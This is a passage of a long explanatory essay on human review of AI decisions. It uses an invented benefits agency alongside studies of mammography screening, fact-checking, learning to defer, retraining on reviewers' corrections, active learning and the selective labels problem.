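Reviewers may also behave differently when their queue is full of errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' readings of mammograms in ordinary screening with radiologists' readings of the same scans in an experiment where half showed cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, without AI, they found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The settings also differed in other ways, so the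 higher share of cancers may not explain the whole change.

The radiologists' rates in ordinary screening are close to the invented agency's 60% and 2%. If officials reacted to a queue of difficult claims as the radiologists did in the experiment, they would catch far more errors but overturn a third of the correct decisions. The agency would then have about 3,630 wrong decisions instead of 2,658.

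Weaker reviewers can also mean that an organisation needs more review. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure how well people handled the escalated cases. They assumed a success rate, meaning the share of reviewed cases that end up right, and repeated their calculations with different values. They did this for all 16 agents and 31 accuracy targets:

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Average share of cases sent to people |
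|---|---|
| 80% | 76% |
| 85% | 65% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 100% | 39% |

When reviewers add less accuracy per case, the system has to send them more cases to reach the same target. When reviewers were 80% accurate, the system sent every case to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target.

The calculation uses one success rate for all cases, although Chatrath and colleagues note that escalated cases may be harder. With full review, the invented agency's officials would end up right on 96% of all claims, but on only 82% of the 10,000 claims the model was least confident about, even with the same catch rate and wrong-override rate. An agency that measured its reviewers on ordinary claims and used that figure to set its threshold would overestimate their accuracy on escalated claims.

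### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether a person would do better. David Madras and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with learning to defer, in which developers train a model to send people the cases they are more likely than the model to get right. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the method in 2020 by treating "pass this to a person" as one more answer the model can give.

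The training records have to contain the right answer to each case and the answer a person gave. The model receives a penalty if it decides a case itself and gets it wrong, or if it passes the case to a person who gets it wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. A developer can also add a penalty for each case passed on, to account for the person's time.

Suppose the invented agency's model is right on 75% of claims from people with irregular earnings, while officials deciding them alone are right on 65%. A 90% confidence threshold would send these claims to officials, but a model that had learned to defer would decide them itself. If that model were right on 95% of claims with handwritten medical notes and officials on 99%, it would send those to officials despite its high confidence.

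Chatrath and colleagues survey later work on calibrating the estimate of whether a person will be right, sharing cases among several experts, and limiting how many cases go to people. People's past accuracy may still be a poor guide to how they will do under a new arrangement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) criticise earlier methods for ignoring how people's effort and beliefs change with the cases they receive. They instead measure how people decide at each level of AI confidence.

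### An experiment with fact-checkers

In a paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Of the 41,969 statements in the collection, 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates using the known answers. Participants came from an online panel and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20.

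In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. From their answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI estimate of x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Under the best policy, the AI decides when that probability is higher than V(x), and people decide the rest.

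On average, people who saw the AI's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the estimate was 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, the AI did better alone, even though people could see its answer and could have copied it.

People mostly went wrong by trusting their own research too much. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimate properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in Agarwal's earlier experiment, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight.

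The second stage, in September 2024, tested five policies on new participants, who judged 40 statements each, for 80,000 judgements in total. In the two policies with automation, people judged only the uncertain statements, and the researchers added the AI's accuracy on the rest.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
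| People with a simpler estimate that has only three levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over having people decide everything with its help, and by 1.6 points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An estimate close to 50% gives a person very little information. Even a statistical rule that combined each person's judgement with the AI's estimate in the best way reached only 75.3% accuracy, so closer collaboration could have added little.

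Selective automation also saved time. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged every statement with the AI's help. When the AI decided some statements itself, the average across all statements fell to 20 seconds, and to 16 when people judged the rest without seeing the AI's estimates.

Dai and Singh went further in a study of medical care, concluding that it is sometimes best not to use AI at all for patients at intermediate risk, whose cases are the most uncertain (summarised in Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). An agency should therefore test whether officials do better on escalated claims when they see the model's answer.

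Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to predict the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. They predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every statement with the model's help, and rise to 86.7% with the best division of work between people and the model. Under that division, people would still decide 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

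This supports the view that the benefit of case-by-case review shrinks as models improve, at least for this task. The prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The remaining errors are also hard to count. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset. The participants were amateurs checking neutral facts, so a benefits office could not use the study's thresholds. But it could estimate its own V(x) from claims that officials decided while they could see the model's score.

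### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Normally, two read every one. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. People still read every scan, so the trial did not test removing human readers entirely.

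*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

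The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference may be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI-supported screening not increase these cancers by more than 20%.

Radiologists also had much less to read. The interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, found a 44.3% reduction in readings. The reduction over the whole trial was nearly the same, at 44.2%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group.

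The trial cannot separate how much of the higher detection rate came from using a threshold to divide the work and how much came from the software's help with reading. Radiologists could see every scan's risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or above. They had instructions to look at the scan before turning on the marks, and to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial also allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read scans without a second reader.

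### Errors the model is confident about

The main weakness of selective automation is that a wrong decision with a high confidence score never reaches a reviewer, so better reviewers would not catch it. At launch, 900 of the invented agency's 2,658 remaining errors are of this kind.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the scans with low scores. The software gave a score below 10 to 69 of the 949 cancers in the sample that screening had found, so clearing all scans with such scores without a radiologist could have missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists caught. Clearing only the scans with a score of 1 would have missed three cancers and left radiologists with about a fifth fewer scans to read.

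The sample also contained 305 cancers diagnosed between screenings. The software gave 122 of them the top score, so it might have helped radiologists find some earlier. But it gave 23 the lowest score. Ordinary screening had not found those either, so keeping a radiologist on the low-scoring scans would not necessarily have helped.

AI agents can be much worse at recognising their own errors. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues, some of Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, although the Gemini models were right on only about 71% overall. Each agent got between 16% and 25% of its verdicts wrong even in the half of cases where it was most confident. Another agent, GLM-5.2, sent only 10.9% of cases to people under the threshold the researchers had chosen. It failed the test of whether it could reliably reach 76% accuracy, and would have failed even with perfect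 reviewers, because they would have seen too few cases to make up for its errors on the rest.

Confident errors often share a cause. Suppose the invented agency raises the amount of savings a claimant may have, but its model keeps applying the old limit with high confidence. The model will wrongly refuse many people whose savings fall between the two limits, and none of those refusals will reach an official. Raising the confidence threshold slightly would not help. The agency could instead escalate every claim that the new rule affects, whatever its score, and audit a sample of decisions to look for problems it had not expected.

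The agency could also send some decisions to a person because of the harm a mistake would do. Afroogh and colleagues argue that in high-risk work people may be worth involving even when the AI is better on average, because they can reduce rare errors with very serious consequences. That is a reason to have a person review, for example, every decision to stop a disabled claimant's entire income. Such review only works if reviewers catch those errors without adding too many others, and the agency would need to test this separately from how they perform on ordinary claims.

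### How many cases people can review

An organisation may not have enough reviewers to use the threshold it prefers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes screening programmes that are short of radiologists, where radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. New guidelines that extend screening to more age groups will add to their work. Double-reading fewer low-risk scans can free radiologists for the scans that need them most.

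If an official in the invented agency reviews 50 claims a day for 220 days a year, the agency needs about nine officials to review every claim, but only one to review the 10,000 on which the model's confidence is lowest. The real saving would be smaller, because the escalated claims are the difficult ones. If each took three times as long as an ordinary claim, the agency would need about three officials to review them.

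The number of escalated claims can also change suddenly. Suppose officials can review 200 a week, but a new application form makes the model less confident, so it escalates 300. After ten weeks, 1,000 claims are waiting and a new one will wait five weeks. Claimants may have no income while they wait, so delay is another drawback of review.

The agency could lower the threshold to shorten the queue, but more doubtful decisions would then take effect without review just when the model was performing poorly on the new form. It could tell officials to work faster, but they would probably catch fewer errors. Or it could review the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores each week, which would keep the workload steady but let more errors through in a bad week. To protect claimants during a surge, it would need officials it could move from other work.

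When there are more escalated claims than officials can handle, they should start with the claims where review prevents the most harm, which are not always the least certain ones. In the earlier invented example, a wrong denial costs $3,000 and a wrong approval costs $1,000. After allowing for wrong overrides, reviewing a denial with a 10% chance of being wrong prevents about $162 of harm on average, while reviewing an approval with a 20% chance of being wrong prevents about $72. The agency should therefore review the denial first, even though the model is more confident about it.

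## How reviewers' decisions are used to improve the model

Suppose the invented agency's model refuses a claim from a warehouse worker who has just lost their job. The worker's bank statement shows a deposit of $2,400, which the model counts as monthly income. Its confidence is low, so the claim goes to an official, who sees that the deposit was back pay for work done the previous autumn. The official overrides the refusal and the worker gets the benefit. But the override doesn't change the model, which will probably refuse the next claimant with back pay too. To prevent that, the agency has to turn the official's decision into something the model can learn from.

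### What the agency records

The agency needs to keep the documents the model received and the model's version, answer and confidence score. It also needs to record what the official did and why, along with any relevant later events. If the employer's wage report arrives two months later and confirms the back pay, the agency has good evidence that the official was right.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends logging the reviewer's action, its time, a reason code and any later correction. It distinguishes four outcomes, in which a reviewer corrects a machine's error, accepts one, changes an output that was already right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. On the day of an override, the log doesn't show whether the reviewer corrected an error or introduced one.

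Knowing why a reviewer disagreed with the AI helps developers see what to fix. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists had two buttons, one to agree with the AI and one to disagree. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to mark where an error was and add a comment, because the same false alarms, such as those caused by heart monitor leads, kept coming back.

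Even with a detailed log, finding the cause of an error can take a lot of work. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's 30,000 employees. For each answer, the system stores the question, any reworded version, the documents retrieved and the component that handled the question. In three months, users marked 495 answers as bad. Developers traced 26 of these to questions sent to the wrong component, such as a question about vacation days in Canada that went to the component for public holidays. They attributed roughly another 3% to bad rewording. Retraining improved both steps, but the two faults together explained less than a tenth of the complaints.

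### Checking the decision before the model learns from it

An override is one official's opinion and may be wrong. If officials review every claim at launch, 61% of their overrides are right. If they review only the 10,000 claims the model is least confident about, they correct 2,460 errors and wrongly overturn 118 decisions, so 95% of their overrides are right. Selective review therefore produces better training labels as well as fewer errors. However, the share of correct overrides drops to about 85% if officials catch 40% of the errors on these claims and overturn 5% of the correct decisions.

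The agency can improve the labels further by having a second official decide the claim without seeing the earlier answers. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people separately labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random selection. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led them to clarify the written guidelines, and a third person decided the other 10. Checking only a sample takes less work. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that uses a library of past decisions. Moderators recheck a sample from each new batch and add the batch to the library only if they confirm at least 95% of the sampled labels.

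Software can do some of the checking. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer support staff worked with an AI that looks up company documents and drafts replies. For each case, staff saw two drafts and marked which was better, whether they had used it and why, which documents were relevant, and what information was missing. Human reviewers and an AI then looked for conflicts between these notes and what staff had told the customer. An AI filter removed 14.3% of the examples before developers retrained the document search, and 34.5% before they retrained the model that writes the replies. With the filter, the retrained search found 70.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 67.0% without it.

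The pilot also compared notes that staff made during a conversation with notes they made afterwards. For notes on missing information, agreement was higher when staff wrote them during the conversation (76.5% against 63.9%), while timing made little difference to the other notes. The official who spots the back pay should probably record the reason before opening the next claim.

### Retraining on corrected answers

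Once a second official confirms the decision, the warehouse worker's claim gets the label "pay" and joins the training data. A single claim changes almost nothing, but a few hundred claims with back pay may teach the model to treat such deposits differently. Developers train the model on a mixture of old and new claims because a model trained only on recent corrections can get worse at everything else. At Airbnb, mixing old and new cases gave better search results on both than training on new cases alone.

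Zhao and colleagues compared the Airbnb system before retraining with two retrained versions. One learned from labels that people made separately from their normal work, and the other learned from notes that staff made while helping customers.

| Measure | Before | Separate labels | Notes from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
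| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

About half or more of the improvement would have come from ordinary labelling. The larger advantage was speed, since Airbnb could update its models in weeks instead of three months.

A test at Google better isolates the effect of retraining. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that flags commands an attacker might use to take control of a computer. Security staff investigate the alerts and label them as real or false. The researchers left one model unchanged and retrained another every day on the staff's labels, giving each label less weight as it aged and none after 180 days. They ran both models on a year of commands. The unchanged model found 43 real threats and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained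 model found the same 43 threats and 10 more, and raised 30 false alarms.

### Learning from comparisons

A label works well when a claim has one right answer. If the agency's model also wrote the letter explaining a refusal, many letters would be acceptable, so no single text could serve as the correct one. But an official who rewrote the letter would show that the new version was better than the old.

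Preference training uses such comparisons. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text gets a score, r, and the probability that a person prefers text A to text B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A scoring model scores each letter, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that an official prefers letter A to letter B. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the choices officials made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability of the official's choice. This is 1.31 if the official's letter scores a point below the writing model's letter and 0.31 if it scores a point above.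 Developers then train the writing model to produce letters that score well.

A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate scoring model. A text's score is instead how much more likely the writing model has become to produce it since this training began, multiplied by a constant. Training then makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese retailer JD.com uses DPO to train an AI that investigates suspicious orders. The preferred text is an analysis that experts have corrected and approved, and the rejected text is the AI's first attempt. Retraining starts automatically when experts begin accepting fewer of the AI's analyses. Experts accepted 82% of them in the first trial. Over a later 90-day period, the rate settled at 86% after one retraining and 87% after another.

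These figures measure concordance, or how often the experts and the AI agreed, rather than how often the AI was right. Experts also spent about three minutes on each case instead of fifteen, so they may have missed more. A test on 1,000 cases with known answers is better evidence. With the training and a knowledge base that experts had checked, a small model's F1 score on that test rose from 0.51 to 0.86. F1 combines the share of frauds the model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are fraud. JD.com's older system, which used rules and conventional models, scored 0.88 but could not explain its decisions.

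Training on reviewers' preferences can also have unwanted effects. When Airbnb trained its writing model on the drafts staff preferred, the replies became more helpful but cited the right documents less often. Training only on preferred drafts that staff had also sent to customers corrected this but made the replies somewhat less helpful.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service model at a food-delivery service run by the Chinese company Meituan. After preference training on a small set of corrected failures, the model learned to pass customers to a person immediately, and it handled only 15.1% of simulated cases properly. Ordinary retraining on the same corrections also failed. Another method worked. It stopped each failed conversation at the first wrong step, showed the model what had gone wrong and how to fix it, and then trained the model to respond the same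 way without that help. Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, although the share of simulated cases handled correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

If the agency's model follows written instructions, its developers may not need to retrain it. They could add a sentence saying that back pay counts as income for the months when the claimant earned it, and the change would apply the same day. JD.com makes similar quick fixes. An AI had treated several purchases from "Treasure Island" as suspicious trading in rare collectibles, but Treasure Island is JD.com's own auction site for second-hand and surplus goods. An entry in the knowledge base can correct that error immediately, and later retraining can teach the model the same correction.

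Corrected cases can also serve as examples for the model to look up. *HIRA* (2026) tested this on a system that sorts financial documents. One reviewer made 1,945 corrections in about six working days, after which the system's F1 score, averaged over document types, was 0.85, compared with 0.62 for a separate baseline that used no labelled examples. As the corrections accumulated, the share of documents the system sent to a person fell from 18.8% to 6.2%.

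Reviewers' decisions can also change the escalation threshold. If officials keep overturning refusals that involve back pay, even ones with a model confidence of 95%, the agency can escalate all such refusals until it has fixed the model.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how rules were written at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company whose auditors decide disputes about liability for damaged parcels. In each round, errors were sorted by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict. Someone then changed the rules and tested the change on past cases. The work uncovered conventions that no manual explained. For example, a comment beginning with "C:" meant the auditor was reassigning liability, which amounted to approving the appeal.

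Programmers turned the rules into ordinary software, which was right on 79.6% of 993 past cases. The language model it replaced had been right on 72.7%, and approving every appeal would have been right on 74.6%. On 1,462 cases held back for testing, the software was right on 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for approving every appeal, although it did find some of the appeals that deserved rejection. Auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have inflated its apparent accuracy.

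A new rule can cause errors in cases it wasn't written for. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) used simulated corrections to 299 answers about medical trials to write new rules. On 1,201 other questions, the system's F1 score rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule meant for a similar group of questions.

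### Choosing the cases that teach most

The model already decides many claims correctly, so it learns nothing from them. Active learning means choosing to label the cases the model is likely to learn most from, often those where its predictions are least certain.

A simplified example shows why active learning can work. Suppose a model has to learn the limit on savings, which is somewhere between zero and $16,000, from labelled claims alone. Labelling a claim with savings of $8,000 rules out half the range, whichever way the official decides it. Labelling a claim in the middle of the remaining range halves it again. After ten labels, the model can place the limit within a range of about $16, while ten random claims would leave a range of about $2,700 on average. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* explains that in such a case the error shrinks in proportion to 2^−n with active learning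 but only to 1/n with random selection, where n is the number of labels.

Real claims differ in hundreds of ways, so the benefit is smaller and less certain. Google reported one of the largest savings. Its method cut the training data needed by up to 10,000 times without making the model worse, according to *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025). A language model first labelled a large pool of cases. Software then found where cases with different labels overlapped, experts labelled those cases, and the process repeated. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing comparisons for preference training this way worked hardly better than choosing them at random, at least for models with up to seven billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* notes that the computing needed to choose the cases can also cancel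 out the saving.

The cases the model is least certain about are not always the most useful to label. Momeni and colleagues had security staff label the commands most likely to be attacks, because real attacks were so rare that the model learned something from each one.

For an agency with a good model, a better reason to choose uncertain cases may be that people are more likely to label them correctly than the model is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and members of the public check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% and the majority view of the human raters on 80.6%, so training on human labels for all 1,918 would have meant using labels less accurate than the AI's own. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%.

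### Keeping some claims for testing

The warehouse worker's claim could go into a test set instead of the training data, but it should not go into both. The agency could set aside a random fifth of confirmed claims and use them to test each new version of the model before release.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers who change a model to repeat every test they ran before its first use. A change can make a system less accurate. When a member of staff at SF Express replaced its 62 rules with a simpler set of four, accuracy fell to about 67%, lower than the language models had averaged with no rules.

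Test claims need more reliable labels than training claims, since a wrong label in the test set counts a correct decision by the model as an error. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) studies how to divide a labelling budget between more cases and more people per case. If officials can make 10,000 decisions for the test set, the agency could test the model on 10,000 claims, each decided by one official, or on 2,000 claims, each decided separately by five. The smaller set would show which claims officials disagree about, and so where the agency's rules are unclear.

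A test set made up only of overridden claims would make the model look far worse than it is. The agency can still include more difficult claims than a random sample would, if it corrects for this when calculating the error rate. A claim that was ten times as likely to enter the set counts for a tenth as much. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that choosing test cases in this way roughly halved the estimate's error in some comparisons with 100 labels but did no better than random selection in others.

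### An hour of checking and an hour of teaching

People who want to move reviewers into training the model argue that this would help all later claimants, whereas correcting a decision helps one. Raghunath, in *From Bottlenecks to Flywheels*, calls manual review a bottleneck that companies can turn into a flywheel, in which people's corrections keep improving the model. Whether this is a good use of officials' time depends on how much each additional label improves the model.

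Suppose the invented agency's error rate after training on n labelled claims is:

error rate = 0.5% + 4.5% × (n / 5,000)^(−0.5)

At launch, with 5,000 labels, the model is wrong on 5% of claims. Increasing the number of labels to 20,000 lowers the error rate to 2.75% and prevents 2,250 errors a year, or 0.15 for each additional label. Going from 20,000 to 80,000 labels prevents another 1,125 errors a year, or about 0.02 for each additional label. The error rate never falls below 0.5%, because some claims lack a necessary document and some rules are so unclear that officials disagree about the label.

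The numbers are invented, but diminishing returns are normal. When Momeni and colleagues trained their detector on artificial examples, its best F1 score was 0.83 with 100 examples, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 20,000.

To compare this with checking, suppose that an official can handle six ordinary claims an hour but only two difficult ones, and that each label needs decisions from two officials. An hour's work on ordinary claims then produces three labels.

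| An official's work | Errors prevented per claim | Errors prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every claim at launch | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| Checking the 10,000 least confident claims at launch | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Labelling, from 5,000 to 20,000 labels | 0.15 a year | 0.45 a year |
| Labelling, from 20,000 to 80,000 labels | 0.02 a year | 0.06 a year |

This supports moving officials from checking every claim to labelling, which would prevent more than six times as many errors in the first year alone. The case is much weaker for moving officials who review the claims the model is least confident about. An hour of their checking prevents about as many errors as an hour of early labelling does in its first year. Early labelling prevents more errors over time because its benefit recurs every year, as long as the rules and the claims stay much the same. But once the agency has 20,000 labels,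 an hour of further labelling would take more than eight years to prevent as many errors as an hour of this checking.

The timing of the proposal is also a problem. Its supporters usually want to move reviewers after the model has become good, but by then it has little left to learn from ordinary labels. On this curve, the model would need 405,000 labels to reach a 1% error rate. The agency decides only 200,000 claims in two years, so labelling its own claims would not have been enough without better instructions or a better underlying model. At a 1% error rate, one more label would prevent only about 0.0006 errors a year, while reviewing one of the least confident claims would still prevent about 0.03, if those claims still held 82% of the errors. The agency should therefore do most of its labelling early. Labels become valuable again when the rules change, because the model then has something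 new to learn.

The agency can use the same reviews to catch errors and train the model. Officials who review the 10,000 claims on which the model is least confident at launch prevent 2,342 errors that year, and their decisions can also become labels. If those labels are as useful as any others, they bring the total to 15,000 labels and prevent about 1,900 errors in each later year. Each review then prevents, on average, 0.23 errors immediately and 0.19 a year afterwards. An official who labels old claims in a separate training team provides only the second benefit.

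The second official's check would add to the cost, but the Airbnb pilot suggests that the same staff can do both jobs. Staff in the pilot each annotated about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who annotated none. The agency would still need labels from outside the review queue, because errors the model makes confidently never appear in it.

### What the reviewers would do instead

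If the agency stops reviewing every claim and checks only the 10,000 hardest, it needs about three officials for review instead of nine. The other six could label difficult claims, write guidelines, test new versions of the model or audit its decisions.

Labellers would mostly see claims that are hard for the model, and they may need help with them. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the raters improved with practice, and the evidence eventually stopped helping them.

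An hour spent writing guidelines could prevent many more errors than an hour of labelling. Suppose mistakes about back pay cause 200 of the agency's errors each year, and an official needs 20 hours to write and test an instruction that prevents them. Each hour of work would then prevent 10 errors a year. Writing instructions also helped at Google, where an analyst wrote them for an AI that then generated 20,000 training examples in about 20 minutes. A detector trained on those examples scored 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on examples that an expert had spent several days collecting by hand.

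At TikTok, better guidelines have allowed models to do some of the labelling that people used to do. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes early models that needed between one and five million human-labelled videos for each type of violation. Later models use the guidelines and past examples instead. One 26-word definition kept causing mistakes, so the developers gave the model a version of nearly a thousand words to consult in uncertain cases. TikTok reduced human labelling work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, without lowering the quality of the labels.

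Reviewers who move into training may find that AI can do much of that work too. At SF Express, eight rounds of improving the rules took about 70 hours of experts' time. An AI did the same job for $5 to $10, and its rules gave 80.6% accuracy on 139 new cases, compared with 77.2% for the experts' rules. The same language model scored 82.7% with no rules, so neither set improved its accuracy on those cases. At Meituan, an outside AI model found the failures and wrote the corrections, while a person approved each release. Audits can also rely on AI labels. To estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, Pinterest has an AI label a random sample of posts, and it checks the AI against cases with trusted labels (Thompson and Farooq, 2026).

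People still have to supply those trusted labels and decide what the rules mean, but this is less work than reviewing every claim. At the invented agency, an official makes about 11,000 decisions a year. Labelling 15,000 claims twice would occupy fewer than three officials for a year. A test set of 2,000 claims with five decisions each would take one official about eleven months, and an audit sample of 2,000 claims with two decisions each would take four or five. Together, these tasks would occupy about four of the six officials for the first year. The next 60,000 labels would occupy all six for almost two more years, but each label would prevent only about 0.02 errors a year.

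## When review records teach or measure the wrong thing

Suppose officials at the invented agency review only the 10,000 claims on which its model is least confident. After a year the agency has 10,000 decisions to learn from, but none of them concern the 900 errors the model made with confidence. Retraining on these records could leave most of those errors in place, and a test made from the records would not count them. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an organisation knows the right answer only for cases that somebody reviewed or decided in a certain way.

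### Decisions that hide their own results

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released.

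Review records can badly mislead a model when they leave out something the judge saw. For example, suppose a judge talks to 100 defendants with identical records and releases the 60 who seem reliable. Of those 60, 6 miss their court date. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 16 would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with this record miss court 10% of the time, but the true figure for all 100 is 22%. More records from the same judge would not correct the mistake. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what the judge saw makes both the model's predictions and tests of the model misleading.

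Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases so that both see similar people. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour they know, so they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. They have the model pick the 10 riskiest to detain, then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

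Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without more crime. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and the results suggested that judges were reacting to details that didn't help predict that behaviour. A model trained to copy those judges would have learned to react to the same details.

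These methods cannot help with people whom everyone refuses. If every official at a benefit office turns down claimants with no fixed address, the records contain no approved claims from such people that could be given more weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using the experts' unanimous decision as the label where there is good reason to think their agreement comes from expertise, but they may all be making the same mistake.

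D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues and says the basic difficulty is judging a new system on data from the system it would replace. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker had information missing from the records, researchers can sometimes establish only a range for a model's performance. To get a single figure, they must assume that the recorded facts explain which cases have labels and that every kind of case had some chance of getting one.

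The range can be too wide to be useful. If the invented agency knows only that 4,100 of its 10,000 escalated claims were wrong, its overall error rate could be anything from 4.1% to 94.1%. But the agency can investigate a random sample of the other claims, which a court usually can't do. Both assumptions then hold for the sampled claims.

### Weighting a random sample

Suppose the invented agency reviews all 10,000 escalated claims and a random 900 of the other 90,000. A panel then decides the right answer for each reviewed claim and finds that the model was wrong on 4,100 of the escalated claims and 9 of the sampled ones.

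Adding these together gives 4,109 errors in 10,900 claims, or 37.7%. This figure is meaningless, because the agency reviewed every difficult claim but only one in a hundred of the rest. Each sampled claim has to stand for 100 claims:

errors = 4,100 + 9 × 100 = 5,000, or 5% of 100,000 claims

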